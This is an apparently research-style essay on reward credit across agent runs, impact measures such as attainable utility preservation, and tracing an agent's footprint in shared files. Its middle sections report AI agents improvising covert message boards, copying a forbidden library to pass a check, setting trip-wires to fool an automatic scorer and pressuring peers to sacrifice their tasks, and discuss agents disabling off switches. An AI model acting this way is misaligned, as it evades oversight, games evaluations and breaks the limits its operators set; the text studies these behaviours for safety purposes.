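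The note example shows why selection can favour models that help later runs. Suppose each run in a long series starts in run 2's position and can write a note for the next. A model that always writes earns 9 points per run after the first, and a model that never writes earns 4. An outer loop that compares the two will keep the model that writes, even though any single run would earn one more point by not writing. This works only if the two models use separate documents. If they share one, the model that never writes can read the other's notes and may score higher.

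Population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even when the outer loop covered only a single step, so selection over a longer period is not the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop was exploiting a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, and so is probably receiving the benefit. When they replaced this outer loop with one that ran REINFORCE on summed rewards, cooperation appeared only if the sum covered more than one step.

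They also tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, in this case the average reward the action had brought so far. The agent chose the action with the higher average most of the time and otherwise picked at random. In 10 of 30 experiments it learned to cooperate most of the time, and this persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when the agent began with one artificial memory of defecting and being punished, and with a previous step that counted as cooperation. Without such a set-up, it always learned to defect.

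Averaging can favour cooperation because an agent's habits come in streaks. In the series of notes, let q be the share of writing runs that inherited a note, and r the share of non-writing runs that did. The average rewards are then

writing: 3 + 6q

not writing: 4 + 6r

Writing looks better when q − r is greater than 1/6. If the model writes for several runs and then stops for several, most writing runs follow other writing runs, so q can exceed r by much more than 1/6. Averaging then counts the previous note's benefit as the current note's.

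The prisoner's dilemma has a higher threshold of 1/2, because cooperating gives up half as much reward as it provides. In the experiments that settled on cooperation, the estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. Given the rewards in the table, about 93% of cooperating steps and 43% of defecting steps followed cooperation. This difference of 50 percentage points equals the threshold, so neither action had an advantage for the agent.

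In a simulated news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders more than about 60% accurate. The results show that designing an algorithm to ignore future reward does not guarantee that it will. These learners are much smaller than a language model, though, and the results don't establish how often large models behave this way.

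Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent in many cases, and considers the selection from researchers keeping the methods that work best weak enough to ignore. That seems reasonable for a handful of choices between finished models, but less so for an automated search that repeatedly ranks models by their results in one shared environment.

We can apply the same test to all these rules by changing only the size of run 2's gain and checking whether training then favours the note more or less. The figures below give the advantage, in points, of writing the note over not writing it, when the note is worth 6 to run 2 and when it is worth nothing.

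| What training compares | Gain of 6 | Gain of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1's reward alone | −1 | −1 |
| Run 1's reward, with an even chance of a reply worth 4 | +1 | +1 |
| The sum of both rewards | +5 | −1 |
| Run 1's reward minus the mean of the two | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Two models' average rewards over a long series | +5 | −1 |
| Each action's average reward, if q − r = 0.5 | +2 | −1 |

Where the two columns match, run 2's reward does not affect the choice, however the designer defines an episode. The row with the reply shows that training can reinforce writing a note without rewarding the note's effect on run 2. Under group-relative scoring, run 2's reward does affect the choice, but a larger benefit to run 2 weakens the incentive to write the note.

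### Improvised communication in OpenAI's training

OpenAI's investigation into the message boards that its agents built in 2026 provides evidence from large models. OpenAI searched past training runs for improvised communication by reviewing chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. It found rare cases in which agents without a communication tool had improvised a channel, and training had reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this probably made using the package store as a message board more obvious to agents in the later evaluation.

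The company gives a made-up example that resembles what it saw. An agent writes a web address containing its answer to question 12 and a request for the answer to question 19, and the address appears on an index page that other agents can read. This kind of exchange can benefit both agents within their own runs. An agent that receives the missing answer in time gets a higher score, and an ordinary policy gradient reinforces the actions that got it the answer.

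This kind of reinforcement doesn't require pooled rewards, since OpenAI found the same pattern when single agents cheated. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced this behavior. An outcome-based reward is the same whether the answer came from the agent's own work, a stolen file or another agent.

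In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Training may have reinforced the messages that helped agents score and had little effect on idle ones. But the model might also have had more worth sharing as it became more capable, and a message board becomes more useful as it fills up. The trend within one training run isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

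OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalization from multi-agent training, in which its models learn to start subagents, hand them parts of a task and exchange information through an official tool. A model that has learned that other agents are useful might look for them when the tool is missing. If generalization led to the first attempts, reinforcement through replies could still explain why the behaviour became established. The main model also trained while the first message board was running, so it could have learned from working examples.

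OpenAI's hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly that the two behaviours look alike. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the collaboration tool and one without, then count how often each leaves messages when the tool is unavailable.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents helped others when it could only hurt their own score, which is hard to explain by replies and exchanges. METR calls these cases "self-risking experiments". In the cybersecurity evaluation, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. Agents with impossible tasks used the message board to look for a general way to fool the automatic scorer.

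Because an agent stops running when it submits its answer, it can't watch the answer being graded. One agent proposed leaving a "trip-wire", a script that would detect the scorer reading the flag and post details to the board. A malfunction could interrupt the grading and fail the task, and the agent that set the trip-wire would no longer be running when the information arrived. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it anyway. Others tried to crash their target programs to see whether easier versions would load instead. If none did, the agents could not restore the originals.

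Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, pressing them to take part. When one agent was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, a recruiter told it that its score was already lost and that the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests that it finally agreed.

One explanation is that the volunteers believed they had nothing to lose. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained that way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag. One such agent still had a very large budget but decided to end its run for an experiment because "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

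The tasks that agents discussed fit this explanation. OpenAI reports that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. But the agents were mistaken about the scorer. According to METR, it did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had calculated. They therefore sometimes sacrificed much more than they estimated.

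An agent with nothing to lose has one less reason to refuse, but if it cared only about its own score, it would still have had no reason to help. A second explanation is that the model may have trained in teams with pooled rewards, where giving up its own points could raise the team's total. It might then have kept making that trade in an evaluation that scores every agent separately.

If this is right, agents should accept more risk when others stand to gain more. Some of their reasoning fits this prediction. The reluctant agent noted that the information had "high value to many" before deciding to go ahead. But the agent that had invented the trip-wire later removed its own because it judged the benefit too small to justify the risk to its task. An agent maximizing the group's total should weigh the benefit to hundreds of possible beneficiaries heavily. This one may have thought the information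 was worth little even to them, or it may have put its own score first.

There is also little public evidence about the rewards. OpenAI's description of how a model can delegate work to subagents doesn't cover how training divides the reward among them. OpenAI knew the team spirit method from its earlier work on Dota 2, but that doesn't show that it applied the method to this model.

A third explanation is that the agents learned to obey instructions. A subagent often receives a narrow assignment and can't see the whole task. If training rewards it when the agent in charge succeeds, it can do well by following instructions it finds in its environment, without working out whom they benefit. Assignments on the message board might then trigger the same habit. This would explain why recruiters had influence and why one agent reasoned that "We should obey collective." It is a weaker explanation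 for the early trip-wires, which agents set up after another agent suggested them but before any recruiting began.

The explanations can all be partly true, and stated reasons are weak evidence for choosing between them. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classified as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as mentioning help for their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

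Self-risking behaviour also shows that the incentivized episode is a limited guide to how agents act. An evaluation does not update the model, so no reward in those runs could have reinforced the sacrifices, and whatever made the agents willing to help was already in the model when the evaluation began.

A small experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could train some copies of a model with separate rewards, some with pooled rewards, and some with delegated assignments but no pooling. They could then give every copy the note task with separate rewards, and vary the gain to run 2, the loss to run 1 and whether another agent asks for the note. If agents help out of a habit learned from pooled rewards, they should write more notes as the gain rises. If they help out of a habit of obedience, they should write notes on request, whatever the gain. If they help only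 when they have nothing to lose, they should stop as soon as writing the note would lose them a point they still expect to earn.

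## Defining the footprint by comparison with inaction

A training rule determines which later rewards a run gets credit for, but not which later state the run changed. To find that, we can compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not acted. In the example, run 2 would have earned 4 instead of 10 without the note, so both the document and run 2's reward are in run 1's causal footprint.

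### The definition and its four choices

Let X be a piece of later state at time t, such as a file, a database row or run 2's reward. X lies inside the footprint if

D( P(X at t | the agent acted), P(X at t | baseline) ) > ε.

P is the probability distribution of X in each world, D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and ε is a threshold. Anyone who uses the definition has to choose a baseline, a measure of difference, a threshold and a time, and each choice can change the answer.

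The baseline is what would have happened otherwise. If run 1 had never started, the fault would still be there the next day, so the footprint would include both the repair and the note. The figures in the example use a narrower baseline, in which run 1 makes the repair but writes nothing.

The baseline also includes what other people and agents would have done. If the document would otherwise have stayed unchanged, run 2 would have earned 4 instead of 10, so the agent's note adds 6. If a colleague would have written the same note with probability one half, run 2's expected reward without the agent's note would be (4 + 10)/2 = 7, so the note adds only 3. In general, if the colleague would have written it with probability p, the agent's note adds 6 × (1 − p) to run 2's expected reward. Writing the note lowers run 1's reward by 1, so it raises the combined expected reward only if p is less than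 5/6.

For a yes-or-no variable such as F, a natural measure of difference is the gap between the two probabilities. The gap is 1 if nobody else would have written the note and 1/2 if the colleague might have. With a threshold of 0.6, F is inside the footprint in the first case and outside it in the second, although run 1 did the same thing in both.

A measure can also count the wrong thing. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Counting changed lines in a code repository has the same weakness, because reformatting a thousand lines may matter less than deleting one setting.

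The time of comparison matters because differences can disappear. If the colleague is certain to write the note on Thursday, F differs between the two worlds on Tuesday but not on Friday. An engineer who compares only Friday's documents will conclude that run 1 changed nothing, although run 2 earned six more points on Tuesday because of the note.

### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

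The simplest baseline is the state when the run began, which an engineer can record with a snapshot. Mishra and Mishra use this baseline in a rule they call delta scoring, which stops a later episode from getting credit for an earlier refund. The rule works well in their benchmark because the users are scripts and the database changes through the agent's own tool calls, so without the agent the database would still match the snapshot. In a live customer database, a colleague might pay the refund while the agent is working, and delta scoring would then credit the agent.

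Penalizing an agent for departing from the starting state causes a different problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a sushi restaurant on a small grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat it. Eating the dish permanently changes the starting state, so an agent that loses reward for such changes has a reason to take the dish off the belt. The paper calls this interference. An agent in a shared folder would have the same reason to stop people from editing their own documents.

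An inaction baseline removes this incentive. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start, so the customer eats the sushi in both worlds. But it creates an incentive for offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work. For example, an agent might earn a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it falls. The vase is then intact in the real world but broken in the baseline world. The agent loses reward for that difference at every later step, so it can gain by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

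*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing at that step, leaving its earlier actions in place. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase to save it, and gains nothing by breaking the vase afterwards.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and it will then break whether or not the agent does anything more. Designers therefore use simulations called inaction rollouts to compare what happens if the agent acts at the current step with what happens if it does nothing, leaving the agent idle afterward in both cases.

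Even with rollouts, an agent may have no reason to clean up after itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Similarly, an agent that switches off a backup service to make a repair would have no reason to switch it back on.

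Whether offsetting is desirable depends on what the agent is undoing. Closing the door removes an unwanted by-product, while returning the vase to the belt defeats the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and giving the task reward for every state in which the task remains done, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes the task. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no final state to reward, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. They propose using a causal graph to let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal, but they don't have a version for tasks without a distinct goal.

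### Impact measures

Researchers developed these baselines to discourage side effects, not to define episodes. Their methods usually take the form

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state),

where d measures the agent's impact and λ sets how heavily it counts. Each choice of d gives the footprint a size, and the sizes can disagree about the same action.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare a world in which an AI system is switched on with one in which it never was. Its goal is

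U = u − μR,

where u is the task it has to do, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight on the penalty. To keep the comparison meaningful, they imagine that the switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through.

Since no two worlds match atom for atom, Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by a long list of measurements, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. Worlds with the same list, V, count as the same. One version of the penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any list:

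R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | not X) |.

The hope is that a system could not gain much power without disturbing some of the measurements, even though they are not especially important in themselves.

Relative reachability measures lost options. For any two states x and y, let

reach(x, y) = the highest achievable expected value of γ^N,

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y and γ is a number slightly below 1. Reach is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. If s is the actual state and s′ the baseline state, the penalty is the average loss of reach over all possible states y:

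d(s, s′) = average over y of max( reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0 ).

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to account for the size of an effect. If a designer penalizes an agent only for being unable to return to its baseline, the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Under relative reachability, the penalty grows with each additional broken vase because more states become unreachable.

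Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most auxiliary reward of type i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

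total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where the scale can be the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). The agent pays for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects its operators to shut it down would greatly increase its ability to pursue other goals by disabling the off switch. If only losses counted, it could do so for free.

The future-task method fits shared persistent state most closely, because it assumes that a second, unknown task will start from whatever state the first one leaves. When the current task ends in state s, the agent receives an additional reward of

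β × sum over i of p(i) × V_i(s).

Here p(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and β is the importance of later tasks compared with the current one. V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps that task i would take from s. A similar but smaller reward applies at every step before the end.

On its own, this additional reward encourages interference, since an agent can keep a later sushi task possible by taking the customer's dish. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an inaction baseline. If task i would take n steps from the actual state and n′ from the baseline state, its value becomes

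γ^max(n, n′),

which is the smaller of the two values. The agent loses reward for making a later task harder than it would have been, but gains nothing for making it easier.

To compare these methods on the note, suppose run 2's task is the only later task that matters, and use its reward as the value of the state it starts from. The table gives each method's effect on run 1's total reward compared with doing nothing, before weighting.

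| Method | Writing a helpful note | Deleting a colleague's helpful note |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0 | −6 |
| Attainable utility preservation | −6 | −6 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | +6 | −6 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | −6 |

All four methods discourage vandalism, but only the future-task reward without a baseline gives run 1 a reason to document its work. If run 2's reward counts tricking the automatic check as success, it also gives run 1 an equal reason to document how to do that. Attainable utility preservation discourages writing useful documentation as strongly as deleting it.

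### Tests on small grids

Researchers have tested these methods mostly in gridworlds, simple simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues tried each combination of baseline and measure in the sushi restaurant, on the vase belt and in a room where the agent had to push a box out of its way. With the starting-state baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. With the inaction baseline, agents put the vase back under most versions of the measures. With the stepwise baseline, both measures led to good behavior in all three rooms.

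Turner and colleagues compared variants of attainable utility preservation in five rooms. An agent passed if it avoided pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
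| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

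The version without rollouts failed the off-switch test because the shutdown came one step too late to be included in its comparison. In Turner and colleagues' simplified version of the problem, the agent's penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would make it 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the value of γ in these experiments. A footprint measured only up to the next step can therefore miss almost all of an action's effect.

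In tests of the future-task method, agents that calculated the reward exactly caused no side effects in any room where the calculation was feasible, and the inaction baseline stopped them from taking the sushi. Agents that estimated the reward with a neural network interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. They still broke a vase in about one episode in eight, and they caused about one side effect per episode in the largest puzzle, where the exact method ran out of memory.

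Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. They scored side effects by the distance between the final pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have evolved without the agent. Across four kinds of task, agents trained with attainable utility preservation had side effect scores between 28% and about 75% of those of agents trained without a penalty.

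A cruder penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from the starting state, reduced side effects more in two of the three tasks where the surroundings were otherwise static. In the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, agents trained with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. A before-and-after snapshot is therefore a reasonable baseline for a private sandbox but a poor one for a document that other people are editing.

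In all of these tests, researchers could simulate what would have happened without the agent. An engineer with a shared file system usually has to estimate this, for example by re-running a logged history with one run's writes removed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a similar penalty to language-model agents, but replaces simulated futures with scores, which other models give by comparing each proposed action with a cautious default.

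### Tiny effects that spread without end

Almost any action changes something about almost everything that happens later. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI system that serves apricots instead of biscuits to an unpredictable voter, who then votes for a different candidate and decides a very close election. They argue that the choice of breakfast should not count as a large impact, because many other small things could have swung such an election.

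Language-model agents are similarly sensitive because they usually choose their words partly at random. Two repeats of run 2 will produce different transcripts even if run 1 changed nothing. If an engineer compares one transcript from each world, everything run 2 wrote will seem to be in run 1's footprint. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent penalized based on comparisons like this may stop acting altogether, because every action looks disruptive.

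Comparing probabilities solves much of this problem. The apricots have no predictable effect on who wins, so the chance of each result is about the same with and without them. Likewise, changing one character in a log file may alter run 2's wording without altering its average reward. The threshold then removes whatever small differences remain.

The more repeats an engineer can run, the smaller the threshold can be. Suppose run 2's reward varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. Detecting a 3-point difference between the two worlds at two standard errors takes about 8 repeats in each world, while detecting a 0.1-point difference takes about 7,200.

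Comparing probabilities can also hide effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. An agent could prevent every one of those accidents and break the vase itself in one ninth of the remaining cases. The vase would still be broken 10% of the time, even though the agent caused every breakage. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare worlds in which the person does the same thing, which in a simulator means using the same random seed. They don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

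The two approaches give different results when the colleague might have written the note anyway. Comparing probabilities values the agent's note at 3 every time, while comparing matched worlds values it at 6 when the colleague would have written nothing and 0 when the colleague would have written the same thing. Both average 3, but only the matched comparison shows on which days run 1 made a difference.

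Thresholds can also miss small effects that add up. If each run leaves temporary files that fill 1% of a shared disk and the threshold is 5%, no single run's footprint includes the disk. After a hundred runs the disk is full and the next run fails. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that many low-impact systems can have a large impact together. They suggest making each system indifferent to what the others do, but describe this as a patch for one issue and not a general solution.

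The weight on the penalty, μ, is just as hard to choose. They point out that a designer who gradually lowers μ from a very high value may see the system do nothing for a million reductions and become dangerous at the next, without finding a setting that is both useful and safe. Turner and colleagues' gridworld experiments show how a high weight, which they call λ, can prevent an agent from doing its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and removed all auxiliary reward, which made the penalty equal to the scale it was divided by. The total reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never went there.

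### Two runs that write the same line

Suppose that two runs, 1a and 1b, each add the same line to the document, and run 2 needs only one copy. If either run had written nothing, the other would still have added the line. Comparison with inaction therefore leaves the line out of both runs' footprints, even though run 2 would lose six points if neither had added it.

The "but-for" test counts an event as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. A standard problem for this test is that something else might have produced the same outcome. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss two fires advancing on a house. The first to arrive burns it down, and most people would call that fire the cause even though the other would have destroyed the house anyway. They developed a theory of actual causation, which identifies what caused a particular event, given everything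 that happened.

In their theory, an outcome can depend on its cause under a contingency, meaning that some other variable takes a value it didn't actually have. In the contingency where run 1b doesn't write the line, the line is present if run 1a writes it and absent if 1a doesn't. Run 1a's write is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is run 1b's.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows only contingencies that hold other variables at their actual values. Run 1b wrote the line, so B must either stay at 1 or follow its normal course, and in both cases the line remains when 1a's write is removed. Removing both writes removes the line, so the pair is the cause and each write is "part of a cause". This version too therefore attributes the line to both runs.

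The order of events can change the verdict. Suppose run 1b checks the document, finds 1a's line and writes nothing. The but-for test still fails for 1a, because 1b would have written the line if it had been missing. But 1b wrote nothing, so under Halpern's definition we can hold B at 0 while removing 1a's write. The line then disappears, which makes 1a's write the cause by itself. The same reasoning applies to a colleague who would have written the note only if the agent hadn't. The agent's note makes no difference compared with inaction, but it is still the actual cause of run 2's success.

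Actual causation is therefore more useful for tracing a harmful line back to its source, since a comparison with inaction would clear both writers. But the answer depends on which variables the engineer includes. If the model has a separate variable for each copy of the line, each run clearly changed its own copy. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as an advantage, because the debate is then about which model best represents the situation. However, two engineers can also reach different verdicts from the same log. *Causes and Explanations* and its revisions are very influential, but *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on them, and compares twelve formal definitions.

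None of these verdicts shows how many of run 2's six points each run contributed. A comparison can give a number, but it depends on what the other run does in the baseline. The table shows how much one note is worth when either note would be enough for run 2 and when run 2 needs both.

| | Other note kept in the baseline | Other note removed from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Either note is enough | 0 | 6 |
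| Run 2 needs both notes | 6 | 0 |

In every case the two notes have a combined effect of 6. Adding their separate footprints gives either 0 or 12, so an engineer can't find the effect of a group of runs by summing the effects of its members.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose using the bottom-right cell. In their example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid, and each measures its impact as if the other were switched off. Each can then count its own output as having no impact, since the laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, but together they deflect the asteroid. Two agents working in a shared folder could in the same way each count their contribution to something harmful as having no impact.

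### Harm by omission

If the baseline is inaction, an agent that does nothing has an empty footprint. Suppose the agent in run 1 notices that a cleanup script will delete the team's only copy of a document overnight, but doesn't stop it or warn anyone. The document is lost both in the actual run and in the baseline, so its loss is outside the footprint.

Krakovna and colleagues accept this result. They use the baseline to represent what happens by default, good or bad, and argue that an agent does not cause default outcomes. This argument is reasonable for a bystander but less so for an agent responsible for the system. Lindner and colleagues point out that for an AI system driving on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline can even leave harmful actions unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, where the car would crash at any moment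 if the driver did nothing, an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

One reply is to use competent conduct, such as following the road, as the baseline instead of inaction. If a team requires a note after every repair, the baseline for run 1 includes the note, and leaving it out lowers run 2's reward by six points. Run 1 behaves the same as before, but the missing note now counts as part of its footprint. The disadvantage is that somebody has to define competent conduct separately for each kind of task.

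Theories of actual causation allow omissions to be causes. Run 1 writing nothing counts as a cause of run 2 earning 4, because run 2 would have earned 10 if run 1 had written the note. But by the same test, every colleague who could have written the note and didn't is also a cause. Halpern says that considering what is normal can settle many difficult cases, and here it would pick out run 1 if writing notes was its job. This again relies on a standard of conduct that isn't in the causal graph.

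Designers can write such a standard down as a list of permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes that the user has authorized. Its measure of "collateral damage" is

writes the agent made − writes it had permission to make,

apart from a few bookkeeping writes. An agent that answers a customer's email, for example, has no permission to comment on a linked internal ticket as well. Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorized write, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first, the rate was 38.8%.

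This method needs only a log of writes, so nobody has to estimate what would have happened without the agent. But it measures whether the agent stayed within its permissions, not how much its actions mattered to anyone afterwards. It also ignores reads, although *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) describes cases where reading something changes what an agent can do later. A list of permitted writes also leaves out duties, so the agent that silently let the cleanup script run would count as causing no collateral damage, and would have failed its task only if somebody had made keeping the document one of its goals.

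## Tracing the footprint in real files and databases

Without a simulator, an engineer has to work out from records what a run changed. Computer-security researchers worked on the same problem long before language-model agents existed. After a break-in, an administrator wants to remove everything that depends on the intruder's actions and keep everyone else's work. Researchers have tried marking everything the intruder's writes could have reached. They have also tried undoing those writes and then rerunning the operations that read them.

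### Marking everything reachable

Goel, Po and colleagues (2005), in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, used the first method. Taser logs each time a program reads or writes a file, starts another program or exchanges data over a network. The log defines a dependency graph, in which an arrow means that information may have flowed from one object to another:

- When a program writes a file, the file depends on the program.
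- When a program reads or executes a file, the program depends on the file.
- When a program starts another, the second depends on the first.

The order of events matters because a program that read a file at noon does not depend on anything written to it at one o'clock. Taser starts from something suspicious and follows the dependencies backwards to possible sources. The administrator picks the real source, and Taser then follows the dependencies forwards from it and marks every object it reaches.

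An engineer who already knows which run to examine only needs to trace forward from it. In the note example, the log shows that run 1 wrote to the document and run 2 later read it, so the engineer marks run 2 and everything it wrote afterwards. The log cannot show whether the note changed what run 2 did, so a mark means only that an object may have been affected.

Administrators can tell Taser to ignore some kinds of arrow. The strictest policy that Goel and colleagues tested follows influence through reads of a file's contents, name and permissions. The most lenient policy ignores all three kinds of read. It follows influence only when a marked program starts another program or writes a file, when somebody executes a marked file, or when data comes from a marked network connection.

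Goel and colleagues tested the policies on a computer running a photo-album website with simulated users. They staged four break-ins and two administrator mistakes, and worked out by hand which changes needed reversing. The table shows the results of recovery a week later. Its third column shows how many legitimate changes would be lost by restoring a snapshot from just before the incident.

| Scenario | Changes to reverse | Lost with snapshot | Strict policy: wrongly marked / missed | Lenient policy: wrongly marked / missed |
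|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal file storage | 507 | 4,154 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Deleted project files | 739 | 5,338 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Altered grades | 167 | 4,617 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Altered database | 3 | 2,557 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Misplaced software | 350 | 5,006 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Weak guest password | 39 | 4,982 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The strict policy's low error counts depend partly on lists of exempt files that the researchers adjusted by hand. In the first scenario, the intruder added an account to the system's password file. Every login reads that file, so the strict policy at first marked every later login. Goel and colleagues then exempted the file. With that exemption, a policy of intermediate strictness missed the intruder's return through the new account two days later.

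The lenient policy doesn't work for shared documents, because run 2 gets the note by reading a file's contents. An engineer tracing agents has to follow those reads and accept more false marks.

Logging had fairly low overhead. It produced about 2 GB of data a day and reduced a heavily loaded web server's throughput by 7.4%. Tracing a week of activity took about an hour.

### Why marking spreads too far

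Long-lived programs that handle many unrelated files cause much of the over-marking. One web-server process may serve thousands of visitors. If the graph represents that process as a single node, it treats everything the process does after serving the intruder as dependent on the intruder. Goel and colleagues therefore split such a process into one interval per connection. Without the split, the strict policy's false marks in the weak-password scenario rose from 11 to 701.

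Software that serves many agents can have the same effect. In an invented example, an indexing job reads run 1's note along with thousands of other documents and rewrites 200 entries in a search index. Over the next week, 40 runs read entries from the index. Every entry depends on the note through the job, so reachability marks all 200 entries and all 40 runs. Most of the entries may concern documents unrelated to the fault.

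Marks spread within a single run through the agent's context window. Once the agent reads the note, the text stays in the window, so everything the agent writes afterwards is reachable from the note, even if the agent ignored it.

### Undoing the writes and repeating the readers

Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, developed the second method in a system called Retro. It records enough about each action to repeat it later, and recovery then works as follows:

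1. Retro restores the affected file to an earlier copy and replaces the intruder's action with one that does nothing.
2. It repeats the legitimate actions that wrote to the file, in their original order.
3. It checks whether each later action that read the file would now receive different input.
4. If the input is the same, Retro leaves the action alone. If it is different, Retro repeats the action and applies the same check to whatever read its output.

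In the invented example, the engineer deletes the note and repeats the indexing job. Three of the 200 entries change. Suppose only five of the 40 runs read any of those three. The engineer repeats those five, and one produces a different result. The footprint in the index and the later runs is therefore three entries and one run, instead of all 240 items, and finding it took six repeats (the job and five runs) instead of 41.

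Retro also looks inside programs to stop the spread sooner. If an intruder adds an account to the password file, every later login reads the changed file. But to log in a user called Alice, the login program needs only her entry. Retro reruns the short function that looks up her entry and gets the same result, so it doesn't rerun the rest of her session.

Kim and colleagues measured how much work these checks saved in four attacks. They captured two real attacks with a deliberately vulnerable computer and designed the other two to be difficult. The table shows how many programs, functions and files Retro had to repair.

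| Attack | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the administrator's password (real) | 7 | 724 |
| Erased log entries (real) | 99 | 100 |
| Added an account, a backdoor and a modified document tool | 190 | 874 |
| Replaced the login program | 880 | 880 |

The checks made no difference in the last case because every later login had run the intruder's program. Even with the checks, the figures are upper limits on what the attack changed, since Retro sometimes has to repeat an action whose output turns out to be the same.

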